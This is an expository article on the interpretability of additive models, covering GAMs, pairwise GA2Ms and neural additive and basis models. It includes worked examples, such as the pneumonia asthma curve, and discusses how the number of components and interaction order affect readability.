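# Interpretability of additive models: how many functions and how many interacting covariates a reader can follow

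## What an additive model is and how its terms are counted

An additive model predicts an outcome by adding up separate functions of its inputs. Statisticians call the inputs covariates, and people in machine learning call them features. In a model of hospital readmission, they might be a patient's age, blood pressure and number of earlier admissions. In the simplest additive model, each covariate has its own function, which can be drawn as a curve. The prediction is a constant plus the value of each curve for that patient, such as the height of the age curve at the patient's age. Linear regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

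Additive models are appealing because a reader can examine each curve on its own. A doctor, for example, can look at the age curve alone and ask whether it makes sense. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of ways to make machine learning understandable, found additive models used in finance, geology, healthcare, energy and several other fields, where researchers mostly wanted to understand a relationship and cared less about small gains in accuracy.

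This advantage shrinks as a model grows. Some outcomes depend on covariates jointly, in ways that separate curves can't reproduce, and modeling these effects requires functions of two or more covariates. Such functions are harder to draw, and there are many of them. Their number is easy to calculate, but how many a person can follow also depends on human ability, which is harder to assess.

In symbols, a model with $d$ covariates and one function for each has the form

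$$g(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]) = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} f_j(x_j).$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]$ is its expected value given the covariates, and $\beta_0$ is the intercept. Each $f_j$ is a shape function, which takes a single covariate, and the sum includes one for every covariate. The link function $g$ is a fixed transformation that relates the predicted quantity to the sum on the right. It can leave the quantity unchanged if that quantity is a price or a temperature, but for a probability $p$ it is usually the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$.

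Hastie and Tibshirani (1986) introduced the name "generalized additive model", or GAM, in *Generalized Additive Models* and gave two reasons for working in log-odds. First, a sum of unrestricted curves can take any value, as log-odds can, while a probability must stay between 0 and 1. Second, medical researchers often know the baseline risk in a population and want to know what modifies it, and on the log-odds scale a different baseline changes only the constant.

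### A prediction worked by hand

Suppose a GAM for readmission has an intercept of −2.0. For one patient the age curve reads 0.9, the blood-pressure curve 0.3 and the curve for earlier admissions 0.4. The score is

$$-2.0 + 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.4 = -0.4,$$

and undoing the link function gives

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{0.4}} \approx 0.40.$$

*Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) explains that the 0.9 can be called the contribution of age because age alone determines it and the model only adds it to the other terms. Hastie and Tibshirani also center each function so that it averages zero over the population. The 0.9 then means 0.9 above the average contribution of age.

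Because of the link function, a contribution of 0.9 always multiplies the odds by $e^{0.9}$, about 2.5, but its effect on the probability depends on the other terms. Without the 0.9, this patient's score would be −1.3 and the probability 0.21, so age adds 19 percentage points. For a patient whose other terms add up to 2.0, the same 0.9 raises the probability from 0.88 to 0.95, which is 7 points. A reader therefore cannot tell from the age curve alone how much age changes the probability, even in a model with three covariates.

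### Where the curves come from

*Linear Smoothers and Additive Models* (Buja, Hastie and Tibshirani, 1989) traces the additive model to a 1981 suggestion by Jerome Friedman and Werner Stuetzle. Hastie and Tibshirani then extended it to probabilities, survival times and other outcomes that need a link function.

Their main motive was statistical. Smoothing estimates an outcome without assuming a formula, by averaging the outcomes of nearby data points. This works well with one covariate. With ten covariates spread evenly over their ranges, a cube that holds a tenth of the data has to span about 79% of each covariate's range, so the points being averaged are no longer close together. Smoothing along one covariate at a time avoids this problem. Hastie and Tibshirani conceded that the true relationship might not be additive, but hoped that the resulting error would be smaller than the error from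 smoothing in many dimensions. A second benefit was that each variable became easier to interpret.

The original fitting method is backfitting, credited to Friedman and Stuetzle. It starts with the constant at the average outcome and every curve flat at zero. For the first covariate, it subtracts the constant and the current values of all the other curves from each outcome, then smooths what is left against that covariate to get the new first curve. It does the same for the second covariate, using the updated first curve, and keeps cycling through the covariates until the overall error stops falling. When there is a link function, an outer loop converts the outcomes into working values on the scale of the score, backfits to those, and repeats.

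Any smoother can do the smoothing step. A common one is the cubic smoothing spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, which minimizes

$$\sum_i \big(y_i - f(x_i)\big)^2 + \lambda \int f''(t)^2 \, dt.$$

The first term penalizes misfit and the second penalizes bending. At $\lambda = 0$ the curve passes through every data point it can, and as $\lambda$ grows it straightens into the ordinary least-squares line. Buja and colleagues proved that backfitting always converges with smoothers of this type. Many current programs build each curve as a weighted sum of a limited number of basis functions. *Genetic Generalized Additive Models* (2026) explains that the number of basis functions sets how much curvature the model can express, and $\lambda$ further controls its flexibility. Both settings also affect how easily a reader can follow the curve, since one with fewer bends is easier to take in.

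Hastie and Tibshirani predicted five-year survival in 306 breast cancer patients from age, year of operation and number of affected lymph nodes. Replacing three straight lines with three curves reduced the deviance, a measure of misfit, from 328.75 to 308.22 and used about four extra degrees of freedom. In a second example, with data on 157 heart transplants, they looked at age alone. The smooth curve showed a risk that stayed roughly constant up to age 45 and then rose sharply, whereas a quadratic fit showed a risk that first fell and then rose. The two fits imply different effects of age, but Hastie and Tibshirani noted that there were too few data to tell them apart.

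Later methods fit the shape functions differently. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (Zhang, Martinelli and John, 2025) traces the development from splines to boosted trees to neural networks. Boosting builds each shape function from many small decision trees and adds a little to it in every round, whereas backfitting refits the whole curve each time. Neural additive models use a small neural network for each function and train all the networks together. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) lists all three families among the current options. With one function per covariate, all three give the reader a set of curves, though trees, unlike splines, tend to produce steps.

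### Interactions and the general form

Suppose that one drug raises a risk score by 1, another also raises it by 1, and the two together raise it by 5. A sum of two functions, one for each drug, can only give 2 for the combination. The missing 3 is an interaction. *Sparse Interaction Additive Networks via Feature Interaction Detection and Sparse Selection* (Enouen and Liu, 2022) uses a definition that covers any number of covariates: a group of covariates interacts in a function if one cannot write the function as a sum of parts that each leave out at least one member of the group. Two covariates interact if no sum $a(x_1) + b(x_2)$ equals the function. Three interact if no sum $a(x_2, x_3) + b(x_1, x_3) + c(x_1, x_2)$ equals it, so three covariates can each have an effect without there being a three-way interaction.

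Whether a model has an interaction depends on the scale. The readmission model above has none in log-odds, but the effect of age in percentage points changes with the patient's other covariates. An analyst who modeled the probability directly would have to include an interaction to get the same predictions.

To allow for interactions, one adds functions of several covariates to the sum. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, write the general form as a sum over subsets. With a link function added, it is

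$$g(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x]) = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\},\ |S| \le n} f_S(x_S).$$

$S$ runs over the groups of at most $n$ covariates, and $x_S$ stands for the values of the covariates in the group. The function for the empty group is the constant, and the functions for groups of one are the shape functions. Each $f_S$ is a component function, and its order is the number of covariates in it. The order of the model is the largest order among its components. A GAM with no order stated usually has order one, and a GA2M, which adds functions of pairs, has order two. Enouen and Liu call a model of order one GAM-1, a model of order two GAM-2, and so on.

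The term "additive" means little unless $n$ is specified. If $n$ equals $d$, a single component can depend on all the covariates, so every function fits the form, including a large neural network. The same function can also be divided among components in more than one way, and statisticians use rules such as the functional ANOVA decomposition to choose a division.

Bordt and von Luxburg report that researchers often consider models of order one, two or three interpretable because the shape functions are easy to visualize. This reason holds for the shape functions but does not obviously extend to a component of three covariates, which has no simple picture. In 1986, Hastie and Tibshirani had already described smooth surfaces over two covariates as more general than the additive model but "more difficult to interpret".

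### Counting functions and counting covariates

How hard an additive model is to read depends on how many component functions it has and how many covariates each one takes.

With $d$ covariates there are $d$ possible single functions, $d(d-1)/2$ pairs and $d(d-1)(d-2)/6$ triples. For 30 covariates that makes 30 single functions, 435 pairs and 4,060 triples, and there are $2^{30}$ possible subsets, a little over a billion. Thirty is an ordinary number of covariates, and one of the datasets on which Enouen and Liu tested their method, about 32,000 hospital records, has that many. With 100 covariates there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

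A component of higher order takes more numbers to describe. If we record its value at every combination of 20 values per covariate, a shape function takes 20 numbers and a function of two covariates takes 400, which fit in one heat map. A function of three covariates takes 8,000 numbers, or 20 heat maps, one for each value of the third covariate.

| Order of the component | Possible components with 30 covariates | Numbers to tabulate one | Numbers to tabulate all |
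|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 600 |
| 2 | 435 | 400 | 174,000 |
| 3 | 4,060 | 8,000 | 32,480,000 |

These figures are only a rough guide to effort. Readers don't read a heat map cell by cell, and one sentence can describe a surface that slopes gently in one direction, whatever the size of its table. For a function with sudden jumps in unexpected places, the size of the table is a better guide. A model also doesn't have to include every possible component. Enouen and Liu point out that fitting 465 coefficients, one for each single covariate and each pair, is reasonable in a linear model, while training hundreds of neural networks is much less reasonable. Their concern is computing time, but 465 plots would also take a person a long time to read.

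A model can have many simple components, or only a few components with a high-order interaction among them. A model with 200 shape functions and no interactions has 4,000 numbers, which the reader sees as 200 plain line charts. A model with five shape functions and one function of three covariates has only six components, but the three-covariate function accounts for 8,000 of its 8,100 numbers. Dropping weak components would help the reader of the first model but do little for the reader of the second, who needs interactions among fewer covariates.

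### Following a whole model and understanding its parts

The word "follow" also needs a definition. The usual reference is Lipton (2016), *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, which criticizes loose use of the word "interpretable" and separates two properties that people often confuse. A model is simulatable if a person can take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. A linear model with thousands of coefficients can be decomposable, since each coefficient has a plain meaning, but it is far too large for anyone to simulate. Lipton therefore denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are inherently interpretable. A compact neural network may be more transparent than a very large model of any of these types.

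Lipton observes that simulatability can refer to the total size of the model or to the work of computing one prediction. The two can differ greatly in a decision tree, which can have thousands of nodes while any one case passes through only a handful. In an additive model every component enters every prediction, so the work of one prediction depends almost entirely on the number of components. With 30 covariates, a reader adds up 30 readings at order one, or 465 if all the pairs are included. The order of a component hardly affects this work, since finding one cell in a heat map takes about as long as finding one point on a curve. Order does affect the total size, so it matters to anyone who wants to know in advance how the model will treat cases not yet seen.

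Decomposability seems to be the natural strength of additive models, but Lipton gives two warnings about it. First, the inputs have to be understandable, so a curve over a complicated engineered score explains little. Second, the meaning of a part can depend on what else is in the model. In a linear model of flu risk, the coefficient for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. A curve in an additive model can change direction for the same reason.

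Later taxonomies classify GAMs by these criteria. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues arrange transparency in three nested levels. A simulatable model is also decomposable, and a decomposable model is also algorithmically transparent, meaning that one can at least analyze mathematically how it gets from input to output. A GAM can be at any of the three levels. It is simulatable as long as a person can grasp its variables, smooth functions and interactions. It is only decomposable if the interactions are too complex to simulate, and only algorithmically transparent if understanding even its parts requires mathematical tools. Its level depends on the audience and on additions to the basic model, such as link functions and interactions. Their criteria for GAMs do not specify the number of terms at which a model moves from one level to the next.

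To compare sixteen methods on 216 datasets, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, classified them by type of interpretability. They classified two modern kinds of GAM, one built from boosted trees and one from neural networks, as decomposable, and only small decision trees and short formulas as simulatable. They based this on the structure of the models and did not test readers. Their classification seems right for a GAM with dozens of wiggly curves, but the three-covariate model above would count as simulatable.

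Researchers disagree about which additive models a reader can follow. The most cautious allow only one function per covariate, because a curve is the only component a reader can take in at a glance. Others add functions of pairs, because a heat map is still readable and leaving out joint effects can reduce accuracy. Enouen and Liu include interactions of three or more covariates, provided that a selection procedure keeps only a few of the many possible ones. Zhang and colleagues doubt even the simplest case, because quite different sets of curves can give nearly the same predictions, so a curve that is easy to read may describe the data poorly.

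## The case for one function per covariate

The most cautious position is that an additive model should have one curve per covariate and nothing else. The main argument for it is that the curves then describe the model completely. The model uses age only through the age curve, for example, so a reader who has seen that curve knows everything the model does with age. Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Additive Models*, call such graphs "an exact description" of how the model computes a prediction. They contrast these graphs with methods such as LIME, which explains one prediction of a complicated model by fitting a simple model to its behavior near that case. The simple model only approximates the complicated one and can misrepresent what it computes.

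### Exact contributions

Suppose that covariate $j$ changes from $a$ to $b$ and everything else stays the same. In a first-order model the score changes by

$$f_j(b) - f_j(a).$$

No other covariate appears in this expression, so the change is the same for every patient. If the model also has functions of pairs, the change becomes

$$f_j(b) - f_j(a) + \sum_{k \ne j} \big[f_{jk}(b, x_k) - f_{jk}(a, x_k)\big].$$

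In a model with 30 covariates and all their pairs, a reader who wants to know how changing one covariate changes the prediction has to add 29 differences, one for each pair, to the difference in that covariate's own curve. Each of the 29 depends on the patient's value for the other covariate in the pair. Van Ness and Udell (2025) point out in *dnamite*, a paper on a software package for additive models, that once a covariate enters an interaction, its own curve no longer shows its whole contribution.

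This property matters most under Weld and Bansal's definition of intelligibility in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018). They call a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how changing a covariate will change the output, and can reliably modify that response. This is less demanding than simulatability, since anyone who can work out the prediction can also work out how it changes, but not the other way around. Their example is a linear model that judges whether a text is positive or negative from thousands of words. A reader wouldn't add up all the weights, but can look up one word's weight to see what removing that word would do. Similarly, a reader of a first-order model needs only one curve to answer a question about one covariate, whether the model has five curves or 500.

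A reader can also rank the contributions to a single prediction, because each curve gives one number per case. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) does this for a model of hospital readmission with 3,956 covariates and 4,456 terms, some of which are functions of two covariates. For one patient with a 93% predicted risk, the six largest contributions all came from single covariates. The top two were 40 inpatient visits in total (0.31) and 19 in the last year (0.30).

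Such a list is easy to read but can leave out a lot. This patient's log-odds of readmission were 2.63, compared with −2.32 for the average readmission rate of 8.9%. The six contributions add up to 1.49, only about 30% of that 4.95 difference, and the rest comes from the other 4,450 terms. Caruana and colleagues say that fewer than 100 terms are often relevant to a given patient, but that is still a long list.

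### Asthma in the pneumonia model

The best-known example of a fault found by reading a curve comes from pneumonia. In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived.)

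Another method in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that relied on the rule might send them home without that treatment. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that, but they could not tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression.

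Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model with 46 curves and ten pairwise functions to 14,199 patients from the project. The curve for asthma again showed a lower risk. Their method fits the curves first and then looks for pairs in the residuals, so a model with only curves would very likely have had the same fault. It would also have been nearly as accurate, with an AUC of 0.854 compared with 0.858 for the model with pairs.

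There are several ways to correct the model:

- **Set the asthma term to zero.** Each curve averages zero over the training data, so removing one leaves the average score unchanged. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes making this edit together with a physician, after which having asthma no longer lowers the predicted risk. For an asthmatic patient who has not had intensive care, the prediction is probably still too low.
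- **Redraw the term so that asthma raises the risk.** Caruana and colleagues suggest this as an alternative. The height of the new curve has to come from medical knowledge, because the data describe only patients who received the usual care.
- **Add the missing covariate and refit.** Weld and Bansal suggest recording whether a lung specialist had recently seen the patient. This deals with the cause, but only if the hospital has the information.

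Deleting asthma from the data and refitting is riskier, because the model could then attribute its effect to related covariates such as chronic lung disease. Agarwal and colleagues make the same argument about race in a model of reoffending fitted to records of defendants in Broward County, Florida. The race curve gave Black defendants a higher predicted risk. They recommend keeping race in the model during training, so that the bias appears in the race curve, and then setting that curve to zero. They expect this to reduce accuracy somewhat.

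Caruana and colleagues already knew about the asthma problem, but they also found similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had missed. These discoveries are stronger evidence for reading curves. The heart-rate curve also led them to discover that the records coded normal rates as zero, so no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. In a model of deaths in intensive care, Agarwal and colleagues noticed a sudden dip in risk at a value of 332 on a blood-oxygen measure. That was the average, which someone had filled in for every patient without a measurement. Many of those patients had probably seemed too healthy to need the test. Accuracy on held-out patients would not have revealed these problems, because their records had the same peculiarities.

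An odd-looking curve is not always wrong, though. The intensive-care model also gave AIDS patients a lower risk of dying, which looks like the asthma problem again, but doctors thought it was probably correct because AIDS is one of the less dangerous reasons to be in intensive care. Whether a curve needs repair can also depend on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) noted in a talk that the original pneumonia model is right for insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. A reader who looks for surprises will also miss a harmful pattern that looks plausible.

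### Neural additive models

Neural additive models (NAMs) give each neural network only one input. A reader can therefore follow each network's output as a curve, even though nobody can read the network's weights.

Agarwal and colleagues give each covariate its own subnetwork, with one input and one output. A typical subnetwork has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, with 6,401 parameters in total. The age subnetwork takes the patient's age and returns one number, the contribution of age. The model adds the outputs of all the subnetworks and a constant, then applies the inverse of the link function. The subnetworks are not connected to each other before the sum.

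All the subnetworks train together. For each batch of cases, the program computes the predictions, measures the error and adjusts every weight in the direction that reduces it. With squared error and no link function, the gradient for the weights $\theta_j$ of one subnetwork is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial \theta_j}(\hat{y} - y)^2 = 2(\hat{y} - y)\,\frac{\partial f_j(x_j)}{\partial \theta_j}.$$

The error $\hat{y} - y$ is the same for every subnetwork, so each one learns to correct what the whole sum still gets wrong. This resembles backfitting, except that training updates all the curves at once.

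Agarwal and colleagues penalize the squared outputs during training, which keeps each contribution near zero unless the data support a larger one. They also use feature dropout, which switches off whole subnetworks at random and tends to spread a contribution over correlated covariates. Feature dropout does not solve concurvity, in which functions of other covariates can replace one covariate's curve.

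They also designed a new type of hidden unit, because ordinary networks tend to smooth over sudden jumps. The new unit computes $h(x) = \sigma(e^{w}(x - b))$, where $\sigma$ is the activation function, so a modest change in the weight $w$ can make the slope much steeper. On the intensive-care data, the new units gave jumpier curves than ordinary ones, and both had an AUC of about 0.83.

After training, the program centers each curve, as Hastie and Tibshirani did, by subtracting its average over the $n$ training cases:

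$$\tilde{f}_j(x_j) = f_j(x_j) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_j\big(x_j^{(i)}\big).$$

Subtracting each curve's average and adding it to the constant leaves every prediction unchanged. Without this step, one could raise the age curve by 5 and lower the constant by 5, and the model would make the same predictions with a different age curve.

Van Ness and Udell use the curves to score how important each covariate is to the model as a whole. With centered curves, the score is the mean absolute contribution:

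$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\tilde{f}_j\big(x_j^{(i)}\big)\big|.$$

This measure of importance can hide strong but rare effects. Suppose a condition adds 2.0 to the scores of the 1% of patients who have it. After centering, it contributes 1.98 for them and −0.02 for everyone else, so its importance is only about 0.04. A covariate that moves every patient's score up or down by 0.1 has an importance of 0.1. Caruana and colleagues list other measures, such as the largest contribution a term can make for any patient and the drop in AUC when the term is removed. They conclude that no single measure is best and that a combination works well.

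The reader doesn't need the subnetwork's weights, which remain unreadable. Running the age subnetwork once for each year of age from 18 to 106 gives a table of 89 outputs that describes it completely for patients in that range. The model could use this table instead of the subnetwork and make the same predictions. Agarwal and colleagues also describe each subnetwork as acting like a lookup table. A measurement such as temperature needs finer steps, but a graph still shows the function well. An ordinary network with 30 inputs can't practically be tabulated this way, because a table with 20 values per input would have about $10^{39}$ rows.

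Lipton's warning about inputs that a reader can't understand still applies. Agarwal and colleagues also fitted a NAM to credit-card transactions to detect fraud. For confidentiality, all the covariates except the time and the amount were mathematical combinations of the original ones, so most of the curves explain very little about fraud.

### Sharing basis functions between covariates

A NAM needs a separate network for each covariate, which becomes expensive when there are thousands. Radenovic, Dubey and Mahajan (2022), in *Neural Basis Models for Interpretability*, replace them with one shared network. It takes a single number and returns the values of $B$ basis functions $h_1, \dots, h_B$, usually 100 of them. Each covariate has its own weights for combining them into a curve:

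$$f_j(x_j) = \sum_{k=1}^{B} a_{jk}\, h_k(x_j).$$

The model computes the contribution of age by passing the patient's age through the shared network and combining the outputs with the weights for age. For blood pressure, it uses the same network but combines the outputs with different weights. Each contribution still depends on one covariate, so the curves are as exact as in a NAM, and the reader can ignore the basis functions.

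The shared network has 62,820 parameters, and each covariate adds about 100 more, compared with about 6,400 per covariate in a NAM. The two designs are about the same size at ten covariates. Sharing reduced the number of parameters from 262,000 to 68,000 on a credit-scoring dataset with 39 covariates, and from 984 million to 18 million on a collection of news articles with 146,016 covariates. But the news model still has 146,016 curves, so it is no easier to read.

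Sharing basis functions across covariates makes the curves more consistent. Radenovic and colleagues trained NAMs and neural basis models 100 times each on California house prices, changing only the random starting point. The average standard deviation of the curves was 0.99 for NAMs and 0.20 for neural basis models. The NAM curves differed most where there was little data.

A model has to leave out covariates to reduce the number of curves. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* describes a way to do this during training. The user sets a maximum number of curves in advance, such as 50. Each curve's input starts as a weighted mixture of all the covariates, and training gradually shifts the weight onto a single covariate. The finished model has at most 50 curves to read, even if the data have thousands of covariates.

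### Exclusive-or patterns

First-order models cannot represent some patterns at all. Suppose that patients recover if they take either of two drugs, but not if they take both or neither. This is an exclusive-or pattern. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be 1 for patients who take each drug and 0 for those who don't, and let $s(x_1, x_2) = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$ be the score. Then

$$s(0,0) + s(1,1) = s(0,1) + s(1,0),$$

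because both sides equal $2\beta_0 + f_1(0) + f_1(1) + f_2(0) + f_2(1)$. To predict recovery correctly, the model would need scores above some cutoff $t$ for patients who take one drug and below $t$ for the others. The right side would then be more than $2t$ and the left side less than $2t$, which is impossible. A larger subnetwork doesn't help, and neither does the log-odds link, since a higher score still means a higher probability.

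A first-order model may fit best when it uses neither drug. *Copula Representations and Error Surface Projections for the Exclusive Or Problem* (2019) shows that linear regression on the four combinations predicts 0.5 for all of them. Curves fit no better than straight lines here because each covariate has only two values, so both curves are flat. They correctly show that the model uses neither drug, but a reader could easily conclude that the drugs have no effect.

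Most interactions do less damage to a first-order fit. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) shows that, once the separate effects are removed, any interaction between two yes-or-no covariates is a multiple of exclusive-or. Suppose instead that patients recover if they take both drugs and not otherwise. If the four combinations are equally common, the best first-order fit is $x_1/2 + x_2/2 - 1/4$, which gives −0.25 for neither drug, 0.25 for either one and 0.75 for both. Each value is off by 0.25, but a cutoff at 0.5 still classifies all four cases correctly.

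The same problem can arise with continuous covariates. Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, simulated 10,000 cases with

$$y = x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2} + x_2 \sin(4\pi x_1) + \text{noise},$$

where $x_2$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The outcome follows a wave in $x_1$, and $x_2$ turns the wave upside down. Averaged over $x_2$, the wave cancels out and leaves a straight line, and the NAM's curve for $x_1$ was indeed almost straight. Their own model recovered both waves by giving each covariate several subnetworks and choosing among them according to the other covariates. The contribution of $x_1$ is then no longer a single curve, so they plot a band of possible contributions.

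Real data can contain milder versions. In the pneumonia data, risk rose with age among patients without cancer, but among patients with cancer it was highest for the youngest, so a single age curve cannot describe both groups.

### Contributions in log-odds

As the readmission example showed, a contribution has a fixed size only in log-odds. The age contribution of 0.9 raised one patient's probability from 0.21 to 0.40, but it would raise the probability only from 0.018 to 0.043 for a patient whose score would otherwise be −4.0. One curve is therefore enough to pass Weld and Bansal's test if the reader is predicting the change in the score, but not if the reader is predicting the change in probability.

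Converting log-odds to probabilities preserves some of what the curves show. A contribution that raises the score always raises the probability, and for a single patient, the largest positive contribution is also the one whose removal would lower the probability most. But how much a contribution changes the probability depends on the other terms. *GAM Changer* (2021), which describes a tool for editing curves, reports that the pneumonia model's predicted probability of death rises by 4.89% between the ages of 86 and 87, a figure that can't apply to every patient. Experts can also make mistakes when they convert log-odds. Caruana and colleagues wrote that six contributions totaling just over 1.5 triple a patient's odds of readmission, but the correct factor is about 4.5.

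Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) made this objection in detail in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* In their example, Alice has a risk of 0.10, Bob has a risk of 0.25, and a risk of 0.5 or more counts as high. Both learn that raising a certain covariate by one unit adds 1.61 to the score, which multiplies the odds by 5. Alice's risk would rise to 0.36 and Bob's to 0.63, so only Bob would become high-risk, which neither could easily tell from the number 1.61.

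Their remedy, the linearised additive model, replaces the S-shaped conversion from scores to probabilities with a straight line. It needs no retraining. If $s$ is the score of the original model, the new prediction is

$$\hat{p} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{s}{5.2},$$

with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. Dervovic and colleagues proved that 5.2 (to one decimal place) gives the closest fit, in squared error, of any approximation made of three straight pieces. A contribution of 0.9 is now worth 0.9/5.2, or about 17 percentage points, for every patient whose prediction stays between 0 and 1.

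| Score before and after adding 0.9 | Original probability | Linearised probability |
|---|---|---|
| −4.0 to −3.1 | 0.018 to 0.043 | 0 to 0 |
| −1.3 to −0.4 | 0.21 to 0.40 | 0.25 to 0.42 |
| 2.0 to 2.9 | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.88 to 1 |

Dervovic and colleagues tested the idea on 36 AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JPMorgan. Participants saw the coefficients of two-covariate models and predicted how a change in one covariate would affect the output. They got the direction right more often with the linearised models than with the logistic models, by 3 to 16 percentage points (95% confidence interval). For the size of the change, the advantage was 23 to 50 points. Most participants said neither kind of model was easier to use, and only one preferred the logistic models.

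The study supports the objection, but it probably exaggerates the difficulty for trained readers. The participants didn't know what kind of models they were looking at and had to guess the rule from a few examples. Someone who knew that the numbers were log-odds and had a conversion table might do much better. The study also used straight-line effects, so it didn't test how well people read curves.

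Linearising reduced accuracy only slightly on the credit and bankruptcy datasets that Dervovic and colleagues used, where AUC typically fell by 0.003 or less. It also made the predicted probabilities slightly less reliable. The main drawback is that risks below about 7% become 0 and risks above about 93% become 1. On one set of loans, this happened to around 80% of the predictions for some models. It would be a serious problem for pneumonia, where 11% of patients died and the baseline score was about −2.1, because a patient just half a point below that score would have a predicted risk of death of zero. Dervovic and colleagues suggest a less steep line for such cases, but it fits the original probabilities less closely overall.

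The objection does not apply to models without a link function. If a model predicts house prices directly and a good location contributes $20,000, it adds $20,000 to the predicted price of every house there.

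## The case for adding pairs of covariates

Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) introduced the GA2M in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*. They claimed that the model stays readable because a heat map can show a function of two covariates, with one covariate on each axis and color for the size of the contribution. They also claimed that a small number of well-chosen pairs recovers most of the accuracy that a GAM loses by leaving out interactions.

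### When the effect of age reverses

The pneumonia data showed such a reversal among patients with cancer. Weld and Bansal suggest that patients who develop cancer young are probably critically ill. A small example with invented numbers has the same pattern. Half the patients are 40 and half are 80, and a tenth of each age group has cancer.

| | Age 40, no cancer | Age 80, no cancer | Age 40, cancer | Age 80, cancer |
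|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Age function | −0.4 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Cancer function | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Age–cancer function | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Score | −2.6 | −1.6 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| Probability of death | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.17 |

The age function rises by 0.8 between 40 and 80, but no patient's score changes by 0.8, because the age–cancer function changes too. The total change is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 for patients without cancer and 0.8 − 1.8 = −1.0 for patients with it. The 0.8 is the average of these two changes, weighted by the 90% of patients without cancer and the 10% with it. If half the patients had cancer, the same four scores would give a flat age curve. So a reader needs to know whether a patient has cancer to tell how age affects the score.

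The heat map is misleading on its own too. Its lowest value, −0.9, is for 80-year-olds with cancer, whose risk is the same as that of 80-year-olds without it. The pair function only corrects the sum of the two curves, which would otherwise overstate these patients' risk. Chang, Caruana and Goldenberg (2021), in *NODE-GAM*, found a similar correction in data on deaths in intensive care. Being over 80 and having high bilirubin, a sign of liver trouble, each raise the predicted risk. For patients with both, the heat map lowers it, because the two curves together overstate the risk. Reading a heat map as a correction depends on a fixed rule for dividing effects between curves and heat maps, as *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023) explains.

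Heat maps are easiest to read when one covariate has only two values, since the map then amounts to two curves. Chang and colleagues give an example from hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On working days, rentals peak around 9 a.m. and 5 p.m., and on other days they are highest between 10 a.m. and 3 p.m. A first-order model has to give every day the same hourly pattern. Several first-order models had a root-mean-square error (RMSE) of about 100 rentals per hour, and adding pairs reduced it to about 50.

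Adding pairs also changed the single curves. In the first-order models, predicted rentals rose as the temperature fell below about 11°C, which is hard to believe. The model with pairs showed no such rise. Chang and colleagues judged its curve more plausible, though they had no independent check. If they are right, leaving out pairs reduces accuracy somewhat and can also distort the remaining curves.

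### How FAST finds the pairs

The thorough way to choose pairs is to fit the best first-order model, try a function of every possible pair on what the model still gets wrong, add the best pair, refit everything, and repeat until accuracy stops improving. With hundreds of covariates this takes far too long. Lou and colleagues therefore use a shortcut:

1. Fit all the single functions by boosting, then hold them fixed.
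2. Compute the residual for each case, which is the outcome minus the prediction.
3. Score every pair on the residuals with a quick test called FAST.
4. Keep the $k$ pairs with the best scores and fit their functions to the residuals.

FAST doesn't fit a full function to each pair. It makes one cut in the range of each covariate, which divides the cases into four quadrants, and predicts the average residual in each quadrant. It tries every combination of cuts and keeps the one with the smallest remaining error:

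$$\text{RSS}_{jk} = \min_{c_j,\, c_k} \sum_{q=1}^{4} \sum_{i \in q} (r_i - \bar{r}_q)^2.$$

Here $r_i$ is the residual of case $i$, $\bar{r}_q$ is the average residual in quadrant $q$, and $c_j$ and $c_k$ are the two cuts. A low value means the pair explains a lot of what the single functions missed.

In the age and cancer example, suppose that the outcome is the score itself. The residuals of the best first-order fit are then the age–cancer row of the table, and their mean square is 0.09. Cutting age between 40 and 80 and cancer between "no cancer" and "cancer" separates the four values, so the error falls to zero. Cutting on an unrelated pair of covariates would leave the error close to 0.09.

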